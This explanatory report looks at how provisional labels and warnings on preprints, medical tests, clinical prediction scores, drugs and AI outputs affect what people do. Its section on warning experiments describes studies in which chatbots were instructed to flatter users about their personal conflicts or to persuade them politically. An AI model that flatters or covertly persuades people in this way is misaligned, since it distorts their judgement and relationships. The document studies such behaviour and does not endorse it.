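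Many people guessed the meaning of "preprint" from its parts and described something printed in advance. Some seem to have read it as "reprint". Others took it as a mark of quality. One student trusted such an article more because "it has gone through multiple sets of eyes", and another respondent thought the word meant "actual fact". The researchers did not count how many people made this last mistake, but it is the worst one for a publisher because the label then increases the reliance it was meant to limit.

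About half the participants had read a version of the story that disclosed the preprint's status and explained what that meant. Reading it improved the students' definitions but not the general public's.

Explanations can change people's judgements under better conditions. Wingen and colleagues asked people to rate the credibility of five research findings from 1 to 7. All the findings had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, but the researchers presented them to some participants as preprints and to others as peer-reviewed articles.

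| Participants | What readers of the preprints learned | Preprints | Peer-reviewed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 in Germany | Only that they were preprints | 4.09 | 4.24 |
| 466 in the US | Only that they were preprints | 4.58 | 4.73 |
| 113 German students | A paragraph on peer review and preprints | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| 727 in the US | That preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Same study | A short explanation from the authors | 4.39 | 4.65 |
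| Same study | A short explanation with no named source | 4.31 | 4.65 |

The word "preprint" alone made no reliable difference to the ratings. Adding an explanation lowered them, but only by a quarter to half a point. In the last study, simply stating that preprints are not peer reviewed lowered credibility ratings about as much as longer explanations, which said that independent researchers normally evaluate a paper's quality and that this paper had not been through that process. The longer explanations did make readers less likely to think that someone had strictly checked the findings.

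These participants had also read the text more closely than most newspaper readers do. In the last study, the researchers quizzed people on the text, let them reread it, and excluded anyone who failed twice, about 30% of recruits.

Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, tested something closer to ordinary reading by adapting a Washington Post article about mixing brands of COVID-19 vaccine. One version called the vaccine study a preprint that outside experts had not yet evaluated. Both the 431 adults and the 837 students who took part noticed this disclosure. Students rated the science as more uncertain when they saw it (4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 3.67 without it), but the adults noticed the warning without understanding it. They did not rate the science as more uncertain (3.51 against 3.59), and those who noticed the disclosure more tended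 to see the science as slightly *less* uncertain.

Putting "may" and "could" into the claims themselves did raise the adults' sense of uncertainty slightly, from 3.39 to 3.70. Neither the disclosure nor the hedging had a direct effect on trust in the scientists or on willingness to get a booster. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that candour will frighten the public, but less so for a publisher who needs the warning to change what people do.

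In an article from the University of Georgia, Fleerackers concluded that the label makes little difference to readers, with or without a short definition. She and her colleagues advise reporters to explain peer review briefly and to warn that the findings may change.

### Two COVID-19 preprints that went wrong in public

Wingen and colleagues describe what happened after a preprint on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, reported an "uncanny similarity" between the new coronavirus and HIV. Social media users cited it when asking whether someone had engineered the virus as a weapon. The paper has since been retracted, but the bioweapon idea became one of the leading conspiracy theories about the virus. BioRxiv added a notice that preprints are preliminary and unreviewed, presumably because of this episode, but by then people were repeating the claim without relying on the site.

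In the other case, the lost caveat hurt the scientists. A German preprint estimated how much virus infected children carry, and the country's largest newspaper attacked its preliminary analyses on the front page without taking into account that it was a preprint. Researchers post drafts partly so that others will find the weak points, and readers who know a paper is a draft expect some. When a draft is presented as finished work, those weak points look like incompetence. A laboratory that releases an early evaluation runs the same risk, because critics can drop the caveat just as easily as enthusiasts.

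Officials also used preprints directly. Van Schalkwyk and Dudek cite research finding that preprints, more than reviewed papers, drove discussion of how easily the virus spread, and even some policymaking. Officials deciding whether to close schools in March 2020 could not wait 14 months, and a caveat saying only that an estimate was unreviewed would have given them no alternative to it. A range of plausible values would have been more useful, because they could have checked whether their decision held at both ends.

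### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In June 2025 researchers led by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab posted a preprint titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had asked 54 people from the Boston area, in three groups averaging 18 each, to write essays on topics from the SAT, an American college admissions test. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google's search engine, and the third had no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, which was lowest in the ChatGPT group.

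Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) published *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* alongside the paper. In it, they answered "No!" to the question of whether it was safe to say that language models make people dumber. They asked journalists in particular to avoid words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", which the paper had not used. They also pointed to the paper's list of limitations and said they expected further studies with other tasks and populations. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted the request on June 21. They later added "passivity" and "trimming" to the list of words, and in a separate answer they now ask reporters to avoid "brain scans" and "terrifying findings".

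TIME (2025) had published its story on June 17, opening with the question of whether ChatGPT harms critical thinking. Its reporter, Chow, wrote that the paper suggested language models "could actually harm learning", especially for younger users. In the next sentence, Chow added that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that its sample was relatively small. It is unclear whether the request about vocabulary was online by then. Other outlets went much further. Later that month, The Washington Post's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?* described viral headlines claiming that AI was making people stupid and lazy, while researchers cautioned that neither this study nor others had reached hard conclusions.

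In September, the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) still called the results preliminary and noted that the study had not been peer reviewed. It also told readers that the findings might make them "think twice" about using ChatGPT for homework.

The caveats that lasted were about the study's status, and they are easy to copy because they fit almost any new paper. The researchers had most wanted to stop people from inferring lasting harm from less brain activity during one task, but a reporter can mention the missing peer review and still make that inference. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* makes a similar point, that stock phrases such as "a single study showed" can leave a result sounding more certain than it is. A caveat specific to this study would have been that the experiment measured people while they wrote essays and did not test whether their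 abilities had declined outside that setting.

The researchers and their institution made restrained coverage harder. The paper's subtitle refers to the "accumulation of cognitive debt", which already sounds like damage, and Chow reported that Kosmyna had released the findings early to raise concern. MIT Media Lab celebrated the attention in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, which described the headlines as highlighting the study's core finding. Reporters who saw the title and the publicity but never opened the page of questions missed MIT's call for restraint.

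Kosmyna and Hauptmann also complained that many people, including journalists, had used language models to summarise the paper. Such a summary is another retelling that the publisher will usually never see.

### When a caveat gets lost

The coronavirus and ChatGPT papers each made a claim short enough to repeat without its source, on a subject people were anxious about. Readers also had little else to turn to. Kosmyna and Hauptmann described their ChatGPT study as one of the first of its kind, and expected peer review to take four months to two years. A caveat about an estimate can send readers to a second one, but most people will still use the first if it is the only one they have.

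These cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often a short claim on an urgent subject keeps its caveat. They are better evidence about where to put the caveat. In all of them it was separate from the claim, either on the server's website, behind a link, or on a page of questions and answers. A notice covering a whole batch of results, like the one on OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, has the same weakness unless each manuscript repeats it.

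Caution is more likely to reach news stories when it is part of the claim than when it is a separate caveat. In Adams and colleagues' data on observational studies, 56% of news headlines were suitably cautious, with wording such as "may" or "linked to", when the press release's headline was, against 23% when it was not. A separate sentence of caveat reached 20% of stories. The comparison is again not randomised, but there is a simple explanation: an editor shortening a story can delete a separate caveat without touching the finding, but has to rewrite the finding to remove a limit that is part of it. OpenAI could have introduced its classifier as a tool that catches about a quarter of AI-written text, which is hardly longer than "a tool that detects AI-written text", and reporters who copied that description would have copied the limit too.

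## How provisional tests, scores and treatments are used in medicine

Some warnings in medicine have legal force, whereas a reporter who leaves out a caveat breaks no rule. Hospital and prescription records also show what people did after receiving a warning, which makes it easier to find out whether the warning had any effect.

### Tests for research use only

In the United States, a company can ship an unfinished diagnostic test to researchers without first proving to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works, provided the label says "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) describes this label as a warning to keep such tests out of diagnosis and patient care. The maker is exempt from most controls, including those that keep batches consistent. A doctor who uses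 the test anyway doesn't know its error rate, and the patient usually doesn't know that the test is experimental.

The label alone does not exempt the test, because the FDA also looks at how the maker sells it. The maker appears to intend clinical use if it makes sales calls to clinical laboratories that do no research, gives advice on interpreting patients' results, or helps validate the test for diagnosis. Some makers ask customers to certify that they will use the test only for research. The FDA takes these certificates into account, but they do not relieve the maker of responsibility.

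DRG Instruments, a German company, relied on such certificates for a saliva test that measures the hormone cortisol. In a warning letter, *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025), the FDA found that DRG had sold the research-only version to several companies that analyse patients' samples, with no sign that they also did research. DRG's website listed diagnosis among the uses of its saliva kits. Both the research version and the one DRG sold for diagnosis measured cortisol only up to 30 nanograms per millilitre, although the FDA had cleared an earlier design that went up to 80. The agency worried that doctors using the diagnostic version could miss Cushing syndrome, a disorder of excess cortisol. It had already warned DRG about that version in 2017, and it now moved to stop both at the border.

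The FDA sent a similar letter to Agena Bioscience, which had shipped a research-only colon panel to clinical laboratories, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In June 2021, a notice had warned the panel's customers of an increase in false negatives.

Research-only materials can also reach patients through tests that clinical laboratories develop for their own use. *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics* explains that a 2024 FDA rule accepted this practice but required the laboratories to make sure the components were good enough. A federal court in Texas then found that the agency had exceeded its authority, and the FDA restored the earlier regulation on September 19, 2025, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine, had opposed the rule because of its cost and possible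 harm to innovation and patient care. The FDA can still act against a company that sells a research-only kit for diagnosis, but it no longer has the 2024 rule for overseeing laboratories that use such materials in their own tests.

There seems to be no published count of how many patients receive results from research-only tests. The warning letters show that it happens, but they cover only companies that came to the FDA's attention.

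### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes electronic health record software and has about 41% of the US inpatient market. It also offers hospitals scores that predict what will happen to a patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

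No equivalent of the research-only label applied to these scores. Reuter reported in 2021 (*In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*) that hospitals had an information sheet with Epic's accuracy figures, and that the FDA did not require clearance for much of the software that advises clinicians. Hospitals and developers had to check the software themselves.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.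 The model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

The two AUROC figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated each one from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating, which does little to help a hospital catch sepsis earlier. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had overlooked two published studies. Karandeep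 Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three outside studies of the original model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a test of the model at one hospital was a poor guide to its performance at another.

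The model's behaviour could also change within a hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had cut their patient numbers by 35%, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. One reason was that the hospitals now had a different mix of patients.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first version. Hospitals can now also tune the model on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, close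 to Epic's own figures and better than the old model's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems.

The new model still needs local checking. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so their results may not apply to a hospital that uses it without tuning.

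The way researchers count predictions can also make the model look more accurate than it seems to staff on a ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction during the stay counts separately. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

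In August 2025 Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better version.

### The Epic Deterioration Index during COVID-19

Another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, estimates whether a patient will soon need intensive care or die. Epic developed it with data from 2012 to 2016, before COVID-19 existed. In May 2020, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and cited a study from six health systems as evidence that it worked for these patients.

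Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, reported that hospitals were using the index with conflicting thresholds, and that no peer-reviewed study of it existed at the time for any group of patients. They tested it on 392 COVID-19 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.79. Among patients who reached a score of 68.8, 74% went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died. But only 39% of the patients who became that ill ever reached that score. The index was therefore fairly good at identifying some patients in danger, but staff could take little reassurance from a lower score.

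Michigan's hospital had considered using low scores to decide whom to send to a field hospital in an indoor running track. The researchers found that 90% of patients who scored below a certain threshold would not need intensive care. "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," Singh told Reuter. The expected surge never came, and staff used the index to help rapid response teams decide which patients to check on. Other hospitals, including those of Duke and the University of California, San Francisco, told Reuter they had decided against using such models during the pandemic.

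Outside researchers have since tested the index much more widely. Patel and colleagues combined seven studies covering 542,983 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. Epic's figure for this index was about right, but hospitals that trusted it could not have known that beforehand, because Epic's figures for some of its other scores were much too high.

| Epic score | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC found by outside researchers |
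|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sepsis, new version | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The outside figures for the new sepsis model come from Wong and colleagues, and the other figures are averages from Patel and colleagues. Some of the averages are based on only two or three studies.

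### Boxed warnings on drugs

The FDA's strongest safety warning for a prescription drug appears in a box on the label. Unlike research-only tests, these drugs have FDA approval, and the warning concerns a particular danger. Boxed warnings are still useful evidence of how people respond to warnings, because they are prominent, their readers are experts, and researchers can count prescriptions before and after a warning is added.

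Warnings about drugs have had mixed results. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* summarises earlier research in which boxed warnings tended to reduce use of a drug, but doctors sometimes switched patients to another class of drug. Public health advisories changed how many patients started a drug more than how many stayed on it. A meta-analysis found that they often reduced use but increased monitoring only briefly. According to *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, there is also evidence that prescribers often fail to follow boxed warnings, probably because many of their patients have several illnesses and take several drugs.

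Getting people to avoid a product thus seems easier than getting them to keep using it carefully. This is discouraging for AI laboratories, which usually warn people to use outputs carefully, for example by checking every flag by hand.

Montelukast, an asthma drug, received a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects in March 2020. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* found that montelukast use then fell among commercially insured patients. The warning is a more likely explanation than the pandemic, which began at the same time and disrupted medical care, because use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising.

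The FDA's warning that antidepressants might increase the risk of suicide in young people may have discouraged too much treatment. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults*, a critical article, reports that prescriptions fell by nearly 50%, especially for children and adolescents, and diagnoses of major depression fell by almost 40%. The FDA had expected more patients to receive psychotherapy, but use of benzodiazepines and antipsychotics rose instead, especially among young women. Other changes in psychiatry may explain part of this, and the article cautions that even a rise in suicides at the same time would not prove that the warning had caused it. But if doctors stopped treating some patients who needed help, the warning made them distrust antidepressants in general rather than rely on them where appropriate.

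### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or better. The maker has to show an effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run trials to confirm that benefit. Like Britain's official statistics in development, the approval is provisional and comes with a plan for ending that status.

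In *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) counted 66 cancer drug uses that the FDA had approved in this way between 2009 and 2022. For 15 of them (23%), the approval had ended because the drug was no better than standard care. More may fail, since some of the trials were unfinished. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 31 cancer drug uses had been withdrawn between the start of the programme and August 31, 2025.

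Confirmation is often late. The same study counted 67 cancer drugs in the United States still awaiting it, of which 18 (27%) had passed their deadline. In China, which has a similar scheme, 4 of 78 had. Withdrawal is slow too. Of the withdrawn American uses, 23 had originally been supported by trials without a comparison group, and these stayed approved for an average of five years, with one lasting more than ten.

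*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* points out that some confirmatory trials also measure only surrogates, so a drug can gain full approval without proof that patients live longer. But the programme gave patients earlier access to important treatments such as pembrolizumab, which doctors use for melanoma and lung cancer.

A late trial is a reason to doubt the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer drug uses that eventually gained full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to gain it soonest. Drugs that initially showed little benefit or raised safety concerns took longer. Doctors can take a delay into account only if the deadline is public. An AI laboratory that labels a result provisional could likewise give a date for the next check, so that readers can tell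 if the check is late.

### AlphaMissense

A missense variant is a change of one letter in a person's DNA that replaces one building block of a protein with another. Some cause disease and many are harmless, but the effects of most are unknown. In September 2023 Google DeepMind published AlphaMissense, an AI model that scores each variant from 0 to 1, along with its predictions for all of the roughly 71 million possible human missense variants. It labelled variants scoring below 0.34 "likely benign", those above 0.564 "likely pathogenic" (disease-causing), and the rest "ambiguous". DeepMind said the predictions were not for clinical use.

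Doctors whose patients had unexplained variants therefore had relevant predictions but no permitted way to use them. But geneticists were already working out how much weight to give such scores. To classify a variant, clinical laboratories follow guidelines that combine several kinds of evidence, such as how common the variant is in healthy people, and give each piece of evidence a grade. Computer predictions used to count only as "supporting", the weakest grade, and only if several of them agreed, according to *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) replaced this limit with grades based on how each tool performs on known variants.

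*Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* applied this kind of calibration to AlphaMissense. The procedure works as follows.

1. Researchers collect variants whose effects experts have already established. Here they came from ClinVar, a public archive of variant classifications, and the researchers kept only entries with a high review status. They added variants from gnomAD, a database of genetic variation in the general population.
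2. They run the tool on all these variants and arrange them by score.
3. For each narrow range of scores, they estimate the share of variants that cause disease. This is a positive predictive value for that range alone. The estimate assumes that 10% of variants are disease-causing before anyone looks at the score.
4. They convert this share into a likelihood ratio, which is the odds that a variant with that score causes disease divided by the odds beforehand. At 10%, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9.
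5. They compare the ratio with fixed thresholds. "Very strong" evidence needs a ratio of 350, and the threshold for each lower grade is the square root of the one above it.
6. They do the same at the low end of the scale for evidence that a variant is harmless. Scores that reach no threshold in either direction count as no evidence.

If 40% of variants with scores near some value cause disease, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/9 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which is "moderate" evidence.

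| Grade of evidence | Minimum likelihood ratio | Chance that the variant causes disease, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.1 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.3 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 97% |

A score that barely reaches "strong" still leaves about one chance in three that the variant is harmless, so a laboratory needs other evidence before it gives a patient a diagnosis. A "likely AI-written" verdict from OpenAI's classifier had a ratio of 2.9, which would have made it "supporting" evidence on the same scale, and a teacher who saw that grade would have known to look for more evidence.

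Some geneticists worried that the new grades would produce too many "strong" results. *Assessment of the evidence yield* checked this in the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. Among the disease genes examined, it found a median of one "strong" variant per person, with a range of zero to four, which is few enough for a specialist to review by hand.

Calibration can also show that a general cut-off is wrong for a particular gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* examined AlphaMissense scores for BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It treats scores of 0.65 or less as evidence that a variant is harmless and scores of 0.75 or more as evidence that it is harmful. The evidence is moderate, with likelihood ratios of about 7 in each direction, and only 5% of variants fell between the two cut-offs. DeepMind's published table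 lists a BRCA1 variant with a score of 0.6 as "likely pathogenic", but under this calibration that score is evidence that the variant is harmless.

Tools also disagree with each other. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* looked at 2,944 variants of uncertain significance that already had computational evidence. AlphaMissense agreed with that evidence for 75% of them and contradicted it for about 16%. A laboratory should therefore choose its tool before it sees the result, or it could pick whichever prediction fits its suspicion. The calibration also depends on variants that experts have classified, and the tool may do worse on the ones they haven't.

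### Why some labels worked better

Legal requirements help only if regulators enforce them. The FDA can stop a shipment of research-only tests, but it has to find the seller first, and it was still dealing with DRG more than seven years after its first warning. A deadline for a cancer drug trial does little if the drug can stay on the market after its maker misses the deadline.

People also find it easier to obey a warning when they have an alternative. Doctors could prescribe other drugs for asthma, whereas many young people with depression apparently got neither antidepressants nor psychotherapy. Michigan's hospital, like officials who relied on COVID-19 preprints, had no alternative. Singh told Reuter, "We had to go with the score we had."

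How quickly users can learn whether a tool works also matters. A cancer doctor can't tell from a few patients whether a drug prolongs life, and a nurse sees the false sepsis alarms but not the cases the model misses. Geneticists, by contrast, could test AlphaMissense against thousands of variants with known effects before using it on a patient. Users don't always act on feedback, as the organisations still running Epic's original sepsis model show, but without feedback nobody can replace a general prohibition with permission for a specific use. An AI laboratory has little power to enforce its warnings, but it can publish its raw scores and a set of cases with known answers so that outsiders can calibrate the tool themselves.

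## Writing the warning: what experiments show

A laboratory that cannot enforce its warning depends on how readers respond to the wording. Few experiments have measured both whether readers reject more of the wrong outputs and whether they still accept the right ones. Some measure only whether people noticed the warning or how much they trusted the AI afterwards, and neither reliably predicts what people do.

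Most of the experiments used chatbots or simulated AI advisers, and the participants were students or members of the public with little at stake. Like those participants, someone reading a published batch of AI results has to decide which outputs to accept, so the findings are relevant, but they may not transfer exactly.

### How a warning can make decisions worse

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory publishes 100 AI-written bug reports, of which 80 are correct. The programmers receiving them can't tell correct reports from incorrect ones at a glance, and accept 90% of each. The laboratory then adds a warning that the reports may contain errors, and the programmers accept only 70% of each.

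| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Wrong reports accepted | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

The warning kept out 4 wrong reports but also 16 right ones. An experiment that counted only the wrong reports would show a 22% fall in over-reliance and look like a success. If only 30 of the 100 reports had been right, the same drop in acceptance would have raised correct decisions from 34 to 42.

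Let s be the share of outputs that are right, and let a and b be the drops in acceptance that a warning causes for right and wrong outputs, respectively. The warning reduces the number of correct decisions if a × s is greater than b × (1 − s). When the two drops are equal, as they are here, this happens whenever more than half of the outputs are right.

This treats both mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the warning is worth having when k × b × (1 − s) is greater than a × s. For the bug reports, k would have to be more than 4. In fact k is probably much lower, since a false report wastes a programmer's afternoon, while a real one may describe a hole that attackers can use. For accusations of cheating, k is much higher, and a university might reasonably accept missing several cheats to avoid accusing one honest student.

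### Noticing the warning and trusting the AI

Getting people to notice a warning in an experiment is fairly easy. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers to two everyday questions. A randomly chosen half also saw source labels and a short note that the answer might be incomplete and was worth checking. This group was more likely to recognise such cues afterwards. They also intended slightly more strongly to check the information (4.72 on a seven-point scale, against 4.41) and rated the answers as slightly less trustworthy (5.20 against 5.39). Their stated willingness to follow the advice hardly differed (4.97 against 5.03).

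People who say they intend to check may not do so. The closest measure of behaviour was whether participants pressed a button that opened more information about the sources. In the group with the cues, 42% pressed it, compared with 27% of the others, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, chance could explain the gap. The source labels were placeholders such as "authoritative source A", so participants couldn't verify anything by pressing the button. The researchers had also written all the answers conservatively, so the trial can't show whether the cues would help anyone reject a wrong one.

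Asking people how much a warning influenced them is even less informative. In Todkar's exploratory survey, 52 people, mostly male and highly educated, rated short paragraphs of advice. Each paragraph had a disclaimer in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top, or had none. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.26 on average when it was in a banner, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People reported moderate influence even from a disclaimer that wasn't there, so their answers are not much use for comparing real ones. Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a familiar notice, based on almost identical averages for AI-related paragraphs with a banner (3.11) and without a disclaimer (3.12).

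People can trust an AI less and still be influenced by it almost as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Earlier research had found that such flattery, known as sycophancy, makes people less willing to repair a relationship. About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a permanent banner with one of three wordings. The first only identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the third added that this harms relationships and well-being.

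The two longer labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change people's belief that they had been in the right or their intention to repair the relationship. The labels may still have helped a little. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest.

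Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found the reverse. Their 3,208 American participants discussed politics with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' views by about half, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale, but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI. The two studies measured different kinds of trust, one in the chatbot and the other in generative AI as a whole. Still, a laboratory that chose between these warnings by trust ratings would have picked the less effective one.

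Several things could explain the difference. People resist persuasion more once they recognise the attempt, according to research that Orchinik and Rand cite, including two meta-analyses of advance warnings by Wood and Quinn (2003). Flattery may be harder to resist because it leaves people feeling understood, and the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not change that feeling. People may also believe that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it flatters them, in which case they would have noticed and understood the warning but not thought it applied to them. Most errors in provisional outputs are honest mistakes, so neither study is a perfect model for them.

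A disclaimer might even make an AI more credible, as it did for one of Todkar's respondents. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this could happen because a label may give people a false sense that they understand how the system works, which earlier studies have linked to greater reliance. In their experiment, however, the plain AI label had no detectable effect on trust, and the longer labels lowered it. A publisher should test whether a warning makes the AI more credible, but the evidence for this effect is too weak to justify leaving the warning out.

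### Rejecting wrong outputs

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which people played doctors and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, judging by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all with the same slight majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

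The table gives people's error rates on the kind of sample that the AI mislabelled. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
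| 2 (198 adults) | It can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | Nothing about mistakes | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Nothing about mistakes | 35% | 24% |
| | It can be biased and make mistakes, but people got no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to emphasise a tool's errors than its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and those who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase.

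The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same wording made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people with both the AI and the warning made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone. The warning may have helped once the AI was off, because the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

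Most participants knew that the AI was fallible. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both assisted groups reported noticing errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true figure of 17%. They still copied about a third of the wrong labels. Knowing how often a tool is wrong is of limited help in deciding whether it is wrong in a particular case. A warning that the AI mislabelled samples with a slight majority of one colour might have worked much better, but no group received one.

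Other research gives mixed results too. Vicente and Matute describe work by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which participants learned about an AI's limits and likely sources of error but still followed its incorrect recommendations. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes a classroom study that found disclaimers reduced students' reliance on a language model's wrong guidance.

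### Still accepting the right ones

In the third tissue experiment, people who read the warning still got most of the benefit of the AI's correct advice. On samples with the opposite mix of colours, which the AI labelled correctly, people working alone made errors 13% of the time. With the AI, the error rate was 5% for people who had read the warning and 3% for those who had not. Most of the other samples were so easy that nearly everyone got them right with or without the AI, so those results show little about how people use correct advice.

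Bo and colleagues chose harder tasks. They gave 400 American crowdworkers two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two sets of photographs of a jar, from which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans inside. Participants first answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

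One group saw the advice on its own, and a second saw it followed by a disclaimer with a request to verify it. A third group saw the advice with red shading on the words that the model had given a low probability when it generated them. The fourth group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, "followed" means they moved their answer more than halfway towards the suggested number.

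| Version of the advice | Good LSAT advice followed | Bad LSAT advice followed | Good jar advice followed | Bad jar advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With shading | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
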